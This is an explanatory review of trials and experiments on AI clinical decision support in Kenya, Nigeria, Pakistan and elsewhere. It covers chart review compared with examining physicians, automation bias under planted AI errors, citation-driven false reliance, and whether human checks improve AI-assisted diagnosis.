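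Low agreement between the reviewers matters less here than in the review of the first version. The reviewers did not know who had used AI, so an overly strict one would have been equally strict with both groups. Random mistakes by reviewers would tend to make the two groups look more alike, so they are unlikely to have created the benefit. The length of the notes is a more serious concern. The reviewers saw only the notes, and officers with AI wrote longer ones (about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study), so some of the improvement may reflect better record-keeping. OpenAI funded the study, selected the reviewers and took part in the analysis.

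The reviewers never saw the AI's advice, so they could not count harmful recommendations. If AI Consult prevented ten errors and caused two, the study would record a net improvement of eight. The study does show how often the tool did not flag an error, because Korom and colleagues compared the physicians' ratings with the AI's last signal on the same part of the visit, including signals the software recorded but did not show to officers in the comparison group.

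| Last signal | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours are informative, since errors were about twice as common after red as after green. But the physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits where the AI flagged no problem with treatment. Some of those errors are doubtful because the reviewers often disagreed, but an officer would still often be wrong to take the green tick as approval.

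Penda staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients whose officers had AI Consult. Reviewers found no case where its advice caused harm. In three cases it failed to prevent harm, including one where an officer prescribed a drug unsafe in early pregnancy and the AI suggested no alternative. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen also died after AI Consult issued several red alerts recommending oxygen. The alerts did not display reliably at that stage, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them.

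These reports depend on somebody noticing a problem, and patients may not. Among the roughly 38% of patients who gave information in Penda's follow-up calls, 7.9% of those who had received an unsuitable drug sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only suitable ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they got the medicine they expected. A patient given a needless antibiotic may therefore go home satisfied, and the error would then not appear in complaints or return visits.

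### The randomised trial of 9,691 patients

Between April and July 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether patients recovered more often when clinical officers used the redesigned AI Consult. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it, and reported the trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). Research assistants who did not know the assignment phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an unsuitable prescription or death. Two family physicians from a panel of six independently judged each reported event, and a third decided if they could not agree.

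Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the individual officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, which can happen when the groups are unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, and that figure comes from the adjusted model.

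The trial therefore does not show that patients benefited, though a modest benefit remains possible. Its designers had planned for a much larger effect, a halving of failures from 2% to 1%. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary-care patients have conditions that get better on their own. Both better advice and some bad advice make little difference to these patients.

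The trial is even less informative about rare harm. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 27 hospital admissions and six deaths to AI Consult. But if bad advice put one patient in 2,000 in hospital, that would add only two or three admissions to the AI group. These would not stand out, because the group without AI had 17 serious events, and chance alone can easily move such a number by four in either direction. Reviewers could recognise the extra admissions individually only if the record showed that the advice had caused them.

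Even if the reviewers were right about every event, finding no AI-related injury among 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,600. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so the number of patients injured annually could be anywhere from zero to about 250. Agweyu and colleagues warn against reading the trial as proof that care with AI is equally safe. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

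The same six family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red-alert outputs to look directly for harmful advice. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 as clearly so. The last two groups make up 4.2% of the outputs, which is lower than the 7.8% in the review of the first version, but the two figures can't be used to measure progress because the reviewers, the questions and the type of advice had all changed.

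Officers followed the advice fully in 195 of these cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered the officer's choice unjustified in 716 cases. Only 82 of the 1,000 outputs fell short of "mostly safe", so at least 634 of those unjustified choices involved sound advice. Failure to make full use of good advice was therefore still far more common than harmful red alerts.

This review covered only cases in which AI Consult had raised an alarm. With the woman who had abdominal pain, the AI erred by not mentioning a test. In the new version, the same error could appear as a green tick, and the physicians did not review a sample of cases with green ticks.

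## Clinics in Nigeria where chart reviewers and examining physicians disagreed

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AI advice for health workers at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The researchers had a physician examine every patient, whereas Agweyu and colleagues' panel in Kenya judged the AI's advice from written records alone. Academic physicians who read the notes on some of the Nigerian patients preferred the plans written with AI, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests gave mixed results.

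### One patient, three care plans

In the paper's example of the AI's feedback, a woman had a joint problem in her right leg. The health worker, a non-physician with a three-year diploma, had recorded a high blood pressure of 163/107 but planned to give the patient naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure further.

For each patient, the health worker took a history and wrote a full plan, with a diagnosis, any tests, and prescriptions that could depend on the results. The software then sent the notes to an LLM. *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025) identifies it as GPT-4. Its instructions were to respond like a senior physician and to suggest only tests that the clinic could do and the patient needed. For the woman with the joint problem, it advised measuring her blood pressure again, treating it if it was still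 high, inspecting the joint and reconsidering the naproxen. The health worker then wrote a revised plan, and could ignore any of the advice.

Nobody carried out either plan. The patient saw a physician, who took a new history, ordered tests and decided on the treatment. Research staff then offered further tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with matching symptoms. That evening or the next day, the physician read all the results, updated their own notes and rated the health worker's two plans, which were randomly labelled A and B. For each plan, the physician had to judge what would have happened if the patient had received that treatment instead.

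Physicians graded the harm of each plan on a scale of healthy time lost, with familiar errors as reference points. On this scale, giving a child an unnecessary antibiotic equals a loss of about five hours, leaving a child's malaria untreated equals 11 weeks, and failing to give the right antibiotics to a child in septic shock equals 28 years.

The study included 660 patients, 21 health workers and eight physicians. For the first 169 patients, a software error meant that the physician always read the plan made without AI first. Physicians tended to be harsher on whichever plan they read first, so including these patients would have biased the ratings in the AI's favour. Abaluck and colleagues therefore excluded them from the analysis of physicians' ratings, which covered 450 of the remaining 491 patients. The laboratory results and direct comparisons between plans draw on all 660 patients.

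### Many changes but little improvement

After reading the AI's feedback, health workers changed the diagnoses in 41% of notes, the tests in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%. They said the feedback had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits and reported a medical error by the AI in only 0.5%, perhaps because they had to explain each one in writing. In a survey at the end, 10 of 18 health workers agreed that the AI's advice had contained errors.

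The examining physicians found an error in 64% of the plans written without AI. About 43% of those plans lacked a diagnosis that needed treatment, and that share did not change with AI. The share missing a medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38% with AI, and the share missing care instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41%. Tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

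Patients would have lost an average of 42 days of healthy time under the plans made without AI. With AI, the average was about 6 days lower, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 35 days lower to 23 days higher, because a few potentially fatal errors dominate the average. The share of plans with the most severe errors fell by about one percentage point, which might be a real benefit for a few patients or chance.

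These ratings depend on the physicians' opinions, so Abaluck and colleagues also compared the plans item by item. In 73% of cases, the physician recorded at least one diagnosis missing from the health worker's plan, and AI barely changed that figure. Health workers had revised many diagnoses, but their plans were no closer to the physicians'.

### What the academics saw in the same patients

Three academic physicians in Kano with four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine reviewed 59 of the patients. Two of them rated each patient's plans, again without knowing which plan had AI help. The table shows how ratings changed with AI, with confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

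| Change with AI, in percentage points (95% interval) | Academics, 59 patients | Examining physicians, same 59 | Examining physicians, 450 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan contains an error | −15.8 (−24 to −7) | −3.6 (−13 to 6) | −0.9 (−4 to 2) |
| Short-term harm | −12.5 (−21 to −4) | −5.0 (−17 to 7) | −1.8 (−5 to 2) |
| Risk of long-term harm | −8.4 (−13 to −3) | −6.5 (−14 to 1) | −0.9 (−2 to 0) |
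| Judged the less harmful of the two plans | +25.4 (12 to 38) | −7.1 (−30 to 16) | +2.8 (−4 to 9) |

The chart reviewers and examining physicians disagreed most clearly about which plan was better. The academics who reviewed the charts chose the AI-assisted plan far more often than the other plan, while the examining physicians, if anything, leaned towards the other plan. The difference in statistical significance exaggerates their disagreement about long-term harm. Both groups estimated a similar reduction, but the physicians' estimate is less precise because each patient had only one examining physician.

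The two groups often disagreed about individual plans too. On whether a plan would cause short-term harm, the kappa between the examining physician and either academic was below 0.06, hardly better than chance. The paper does not report how often the academics agreed with each other, so some of this disagreement could be what any two reviewers would show.

The team picked the 59 patients because the examining physician had rated the plan without AI as very harmful, or had rated the two plans very differently. Because the sample was not random, nobody knows whether the academics would have preferred the AI-assisted plans for the other patients. *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2025), the plan registered before the study began, also listed the academics' ratings as a secondary outcome. The finding of little improvement is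 therefore better supported than the contrast between the two groups of reviewers.

When the team read through the cases, the disagreement seemed to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, like the woman with the joint problem. The AI prompted health workers to address it, and the academics gave more credit for this than the examining physicians did. Abaluck and colleagues, in the World Bank's version of the paper, describe the improvement seen by the academics as better management of long-term risk. The AI had been instructed to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless the patient showed signs of severe heart disease, but in the published example it put high blood pressure first.

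The academics may have been right, since high blood pressure can cause a stroke years later and they had more training than the examining physicians. But a physician who had talked to the woman might have concluded that she wanted help with her leg and would not keep taking daily tablets for a condition she couldn't feel. The study cannot show which group was right, because it did not follow patients for years and nobody carried out the health workers' plans.

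### Laboratory tests as a check on the reviewers

Blood and urine test results don't depend on a physician's habits or the quality of the notes. The table compares the tests each plan called for with the screening results. "Negative" includes untested patients who had no matching symptoms.

| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 15 of 575 | 15 of 354 | 49 of 449 |
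| Cases in which a test was ordered: health worker alone | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Health worker with AI | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Examining physician | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Tests ordered for negative patients: health worker alone | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| Health worker with AI | 278 | 38 | 60 |
| Examining physician | 129 | 11 | 16 |

With AI, health workers ordered fewer needless malaria tests but more needless tests for urinary infection and anaemia. The additional tests found one more case of each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on cost, and a urine test costs only about 50 cents. Treatment hardly changed. Health workers planned the wrong treatment for one of these conditions in 7.4% of checks, and AI lowered that by 0.4 percentage points, with an interval from 1.2 lower to 0.4 higher.

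The one malaria case that dropped out involved a misunderstanding. The AI had advised making sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug.

The examining physicians did not do well on this check either. They ordered an anaemia test for only 4 of the 49 patients who had the condition, no more than the health workers had without AI. They saw the screening results before rating the plans, so they could correct for these misses. They could not correct for overlooking some other disease, and might have marked down a health worker who had found it.

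The tests support the examining physicians' view that AI did little for these three conditions. However, they cover only a small part of medicine, and malaria was rare because the study took place in the dry season. They also do not show which group of reviewers was right about high blood pressure.

### Why health workers did not filter the advice

The usual safeguard for such a system is a person who decides which advice to follow. To test this safeguard, Abaluck and colleagues had another LLM, GPT-5, sort the AI's suggestions by whether they would bring the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. The AI suggested 3.8 changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had an unclear effect.

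Health workers followed 37% of the suggested changes that would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away, so they were barely better than chance at picking the helpful ones. Unlike the Kenyan figures on harmful advice, this count covers only suggested changes, so inaction cannot inflate it. However, GPT-5 sorted the changes, and its mistakes may have hidden some real skill. The physician's plan was also not always the better one.

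Much of the advice also missed the main problems. In preliminary slides with the same title as the registered plan, Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) counted an average of 3.7 differences between the health worker's notes and the physician's. The AI made a relevant suggestion about fewer than 10% of these differences, and health workers acted on about 3%.

### Judging a record and judging a patient

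An AI adviser that reads only the notes can make them more consistent without making them more accurate. In an invented case, a man has been coughing for two months, but the health worker asks only about the past few days and writes "cough and fever, two days". The plan is an antibiotic without a dose. The AI adds the dose, fluids and a date for a return visit. A reviewer comparing the two versions will prefer the second. A physician who sees the man asks how long he has been coughing and whether he has lost weight, and suspects tuberculosis. That physician will judge both plans equally wrong, because the AI improved the treatment for an illness the man doesn't have.

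Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, compared visit notes with video recordings of 49 visits to American clinics. Only 15 of the notes fully covered the medical issues patients raised. The reviewers nevertheless gave the notes an average of 4.6 out of 5 for internal consistency, their highest mark, and 3.7 for thoroughness, their lowest. Someone reading only the notes could have confirmed that they were consistent but would not have known what was missing.

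Notes can also describe things that did not happen. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, by Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), reports on 180 visits in which observers followed nine trainee emergency doctors. The observers could confirm only 53% of the physical examinations that the notes described in checkable terms. Most of the unconfirmed examinations were of body parts unrelated to the complaint. When patients had abdominal or urinary symptoms, the observers could not confirm 3 of 55 abdominal or genital examinations and 27 of 33 ear, nose or throat examinations. Notes may therefore be more reliable on the main complaint than the overall 53% suggests.

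Medical records sometimes contain too little information for reviewers to judge the care. *Medical errors in primary care clinics* reports an audit of 1,753 records from clinics staffed mostly by medical assistants. About half the records had no adequate history or physical examination, and the auditors could not decide whether the medication was right in 28% of cases.

### Does this explain the disagreement in Kano?

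The academics did not examine the patients, but this explains less of the disagreement than it first appears to. They had the health workers' notes, the examining physician's notes and all the test results. They lacked only what the physician had noticed and not written down, such as how ill the patient looked or how she reacted to the idea of long-term treatment. They also reported a serious error in the physicians' own care in only two of the visits.

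AI also showed little sign of making the plans more consistent, at least for the three screened conditions. Sautmann and colleagues found contradictions, such as treating a disease without ordering the test for it or prescribing the wrong drug for the stated diagnosis, in 8.6% of checks without AI and in about the same share with it. GPT-5's ratings of the plans' potential harm showed no significant improvement with AI. GPT-5 also saw only text, so reviewing text instead of examining the patient is evidently not enough to make a reviewer prefer the AI-assisted plan.

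The health workers' poor notes may also have misled the AI. Abaluck and colleagues tested this by replacing the history and examination findings in each note with the physician's, leaving the health worker's diagnosis and plan unchanged, and asking the AI for new feedback. Its suggestions about prescriptions and tests improved somewhat, but it still made about 1.2 suggestions per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's, compared with 1.3 before. Missing information therefore explains only a small part of the AI's failure to help, unless the physicians' notes were also badly incomplete. Nor can missing information have favoured either version of the plan in the ratings, since the same health worker wrote both with the same knowledge of the patient.

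The physicians' habits are harder to rule out. Each physician compared the health worker's plans with their own treatment, so a sensible plan that differed from their usual practice could count as an error. Only six physicians rated the 450 patients. If all six tended to leave high blood pressure alone when a patient came about something else, they would have given the AI no credit for raising it.

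Hostility to AI is a less likely explanation, because the physicians gave better ratings to the plans they believed were AI-assisted. They correctly guessed which plan had AI help 58% of the time, slightly more than chance, and accounting for their guesses hardly changed the results.

The remaining explanations are that the academics knew more about long-term risk, that the physicians knew more about the patients, and that small numbers exaggerated the gap. All three may have contributed. To separate them, the academics would have to rate a random sample of patients, with some academics examining the patients first.

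### Studies that rest on chart review alone

If Abaluck and colleagues had relied on the health workers' satisfaction and the academics' ratings, they would probably have reported a clear benefit. Many evaluations of medical AI have only this kind of evidence. For example, some of the reduction in diagnostic errors that Korom and colleagues found in Kenya could come from better plans for incompletely described illnesses.

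The later Kenyan trial shows a similar gap between notes and outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues report that in the 2,000 records reviewers read, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 28% to 136%). Treatment plans and the completeness of the notes improved about as much. Yet treatment failed about as often in both groups, and the researchers found no difference in correct antibiotic use or in new diagnoses of high blood pressure. The antibiotic comparison was small, however, so it does not rule out a benefit from the better notes.

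Chart review is still useful for errors that are visible in the chart, such as a wrong dose, a drug that conflicts with a recorded allergy or an abnormal result that nobody acted on. But it is weak evidence that a diagnosis was right. It can also underestimate an AI system, for example if the AI prompts a health worker to ask a useful question and the answer is never recorded.

Researchers can reduce this weakness by having a second clinician examine a random sample of the patients. They can also send trained actors to a clinic unannounced with a rehearsed illness, so that they know what the doctor should find. *Vignette Research Methodology* describes a comparison that used such actors as the standard, in which doctors' answers to written test cases reflected the quality of their care more closely than their charts did. Actors cannot fake a blood result, however, so when a simple test can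 detect a disease, researchers have to test everyone with matching symptoms, whether or not a clinician suspects the disease. In Kano, relying on the physicians' own test orders would have missed 45 of the 49 cases of anaemia.

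## Whether a single doctor notices an AI error

The health workers in Kano were barely better than chance at picking out the AI's helpful suggestions, but nobody could be certain which suggestions were wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking cases with a known answer and deliberately making some of the AI's advice wrong. Doctors then work through the cases without being told which advice is wrong. The researchers count how many errors the doctors correct, or compare the doctors' scores with those of doctors who received correct advice.

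In an experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

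| Readers | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The percentages do not apply to hospitals, because the researchers chose how often the suggestions were wrong and what the errors looked like. The readers' automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output, could be stronger or weaker with real software.

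### 44 physicians, six cases and three planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., NEJM AI, 2026) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

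*Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a registry entry for the trial on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. In an invented example, a man has sudden, tearing pain that moves from his chest to his back, and his blood pressure differs between his arms. These are signs of a tear in the wall of the aorta. The altered advice lists a heart attack as the most likely diagnosis, cites the chest pain as evidence and recommends blood thinners, which could kill him.

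Three physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received the errors. The AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) describes the scale, which gives points for three plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the top diagnosis and the next steps. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, an American trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, appears to use the same scale, with 19 points per case. Twelve points are for findings and two are for the top diagnosis. A doctor who followed the AI to a wrong top diagnosis and wrong next steps, but otherwise reasoned well, would lose only 4 of the 19 points, or 21%.

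| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages appear to include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the group offered wrong advice must have scored about 23 points lower on the three altered cases, or roughly 62% instead of 85%. The drop was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice, since nearly a third of the physicians never consulted ChatGPT.

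The trial therefore gives good evidence that wrong advice made diagnoses worse, even among physicians who had learned to distrust it. It does not show how often physicians caught the errors, because a physician could reject the wrong diagnosis and still lose points elsewhere.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same damage?

The physicians in the comparison group received correct advice, which raises scores, so the 23-point gap combines the harm of wrong advice with the missing benefit of correct advice. In Everett and colleagues' trial, American physicians scored 75% without AI. If the Pakistani physicians would also have scored 75% on the altered cases without AI, 10 of the 23 points would come from the missing benefit and 13 from the harm.

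Wrong information might also mislead doctors whatever its source. A mistaken diagnosis of heart attack in a referral letter may mislead the next doctor as much as the same mistake from a chatbot, and then "automation bias" would be the wrong name for the effect. To test this, a trial would need one group that received the same wrong recommendations, word for word, from a supposed colleague, and another that received no advice. The difference in accuracy between these two groups would measure the harm done by wrong advice in general, and any further drop among doctors told that the advice came from AI would be automation bias.

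Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) used a similar design with advice on X-rays in *Do as AI say*. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), humans had written all the advice, and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI advice. But in a follow-up that gave only correct advice, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians were more accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI.

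The objection is therefore plausible, but changing a label does not test everything that is new about an LLM. An LLM can write a fluent argument tailored to each patient, and few doctors have a colleague who does that for every case. The patient is harmed either way, but the cause matters more to a hospital, because warnings about AI will not help much if doctors are poor at rejecting any well-written wrong advice.

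### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when doctors check an AI's sources, as they are often told to do. The researchers built CORA, a program that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to them. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer with its citations, judged whether each citation supported it, and could then change their own answer. The researchers didn't plant any errors because the underlying model, Llama-4 Scout, made enough of its own.

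With CORA's help, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But how well they resisted wrong answers depended heavily on the citations.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

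These physicians did not accept every answer. They looked for a supporting citation, which is usually a good sign. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found one and on 65.8% of the others. The physicians were misled when a citation appeared to support a wrong answer.

The bottom row of the table covers only 48 decisions, and the physicians themselves judged whether the citations supported the answer. Chanda and colleagues told them to judge this regardless of whether they believed the answer, but doctors who were already persuaded may still have read the source more generously. The apparent support could be partly a result of the doctor's change of mind. A trial could settle this by attaching supportive-looking citations to a random selection of wrong answers.

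Other evidence suggests that clinical experience offers some protection against wrong AI advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarises a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues, in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool for skin diagnosis that explained its reasoning. When the AI was wrong, its explanations lowered lay people's accuracy by about 21%, but primary-care physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy among 111 medical students, while correct ones did not significantly raise it.

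The accuracy of the physicians in Xu's study remained steady, which is hard to reconcile with the Pakistani result. The task may explain some of the difference, because a doctor can check an explanation against the patient's skin, whereas nothing visible may contradict a wrong argument about a written case. Physicians' resistance to AI errors evidently varies with the task, so a single percentage cannot describe it.

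### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

A doctor who misses an AI error at first might still notice it from what happens to the patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician imagined treating 60 patients who had a fictitious disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

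The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. The physicians nevertheless gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

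The physicians' tendency to treat "highly sensitive" patients more often helped to hide the error. At these treatment rates, a physician would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, but only about 14 of the 30 others, so the label looked correct. To notice the error, the physicians would have had to compare only the treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups.

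In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so its effectiveness was zero. The physicians still rated it at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" group and 47.2 for the others. Some may have reported how many treated patients recovered instead of how much the drug had helped. That would explain the first rating but not the gap between the two groups.

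In this artificial setting, the physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no history or examination to go by, so trusting the label was a reasonable starting point, as Vinas and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments also had no comparison group that received the same labels from a human expert, so they can't show whether it mattered that the labels came from an AI. But they do show that doctors can keep believing an AI's classification after receiving evidence against it 60 times in a row.

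### Answering before seeing the AI's advice

Having doctors decide before they see the AI's answer might help them notice its errors. Columbia DBMI reports that people in the skin study deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion. Even physicians did this, and the effect was particularly strong when the suggestion came with an LLM's explanation.

Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 American physicians to see output from a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after writing their own assessment of up to six cases. Those who saw it first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

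This is consistent with the finding about deference, because the AI scored 87% on its own and physicians who deferred to it usually gained. The trial included no planted errors, so it cannot show whether consulting the AI before or after answering protects better against a wrong answer. It does show that consulting an AI can make a good decision worse. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they read the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

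Deciding before seeing the AI's answer added about a minute per case in this trial, but it offers limited protection. In Chanda's study, physicians always answered first, and they still abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers when a citation seemed to support the wrong one. Keeping the two opinions separate also means hiding the doctor's from the AI, because GPT-4 sometimes copied the physicians' diagnoses even when told to disregard them.

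### Reminders and coloured confidence signals

*Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* cites a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which standard warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong hardly changed medical students' diagnoses. The students already gave its advice less weight than people usually give to advice. Training doctors to pause and question their own reasoning, known as cognitive forcing, may not help either. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which it failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students.

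A warning about a particular answer seems more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in the advice for three. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings by three LLMs from different families.

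The physicians with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they received the reminder and the colours together, the trial cannot show which helped. Some of the gain may have come from green lights that encouraged physicians to follow sound advice.

Testing with planted errors probably makes the coloured signals look more reliable than they are. When a researcher inserts an error into a sound recommendation, other LLMs will probably disagree with it, and the light turns red. But different LLMs often make the same errors on their own, as in the eight Polish cases that all five systems missed. The other models might then agree with the wrong answer, and a green light would make the doctor less likely to question it. The next test of these signals should use errors that an AI model made on its own.

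### The case against a human check

A doctor's check can make care worse if the AI is more accurate than the doctor, according to an August 2026 JAMA essay by Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, described in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They expect AI working alone to be ready for some, perhaps many, clinical tasks by 2030. Their evidence includes a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. They add that people tend to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and that doctors may lose skills they no longer practise.

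Two of the paper's four authors have a stake in its conclusion. Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases.

Their central evidence comes from independent researchers. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, in medicine and many other fields. They measured effects in standard deviations so that they could combine different kinds of score. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

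Two tasks from a single study illustrate the pattern.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong about it, while people who are poor at the task override the AI when it is right. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average, which is a reason for caution about the coloured signals.

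Medical trials show that physicians using an AI can do worse than the AI alone, but that this is not inevitable. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with an LLM scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the LLM alone scored 16 points above the group without it. In the NOHARM trial, physicians left out good advice that the AI had given them. But Everett and colleagues tested a system designed for collaboration on the same cases as the 2024 trial, and found no significant difference between the physicians who used it and the AI alone.

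Average accuracy can also hide whether a doctor's check prevents serious harm. Suppose an AI is right about 90 of 100 patients. A doctor corrects four of its ten errors but replaces seven right answers with wrong ones, so accuracy drops to 87%. If the four corrected errors were missed ruptured aneurysms and the seven new ones were misnamed harmless rashes, the check saved lives. If the doctor corrected the rashes but missed the aneurysms, the AI's answers should have been left alone. The meta-analysis does not weigh errors by their consequences, so it does not show whether a doctor's check protects patients from the most dangerous ones.

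### Using an AI's answer and reviewing it

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. The physicians in Pakistan also worked this way. They had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, about as long as a Penda clinical officer has when seeing five patients an hour. In that time they had to read the history, list three diagnoses and weigh the findings for and against each. Their task was to diagnose the patient, and they could check the AI while doing so.

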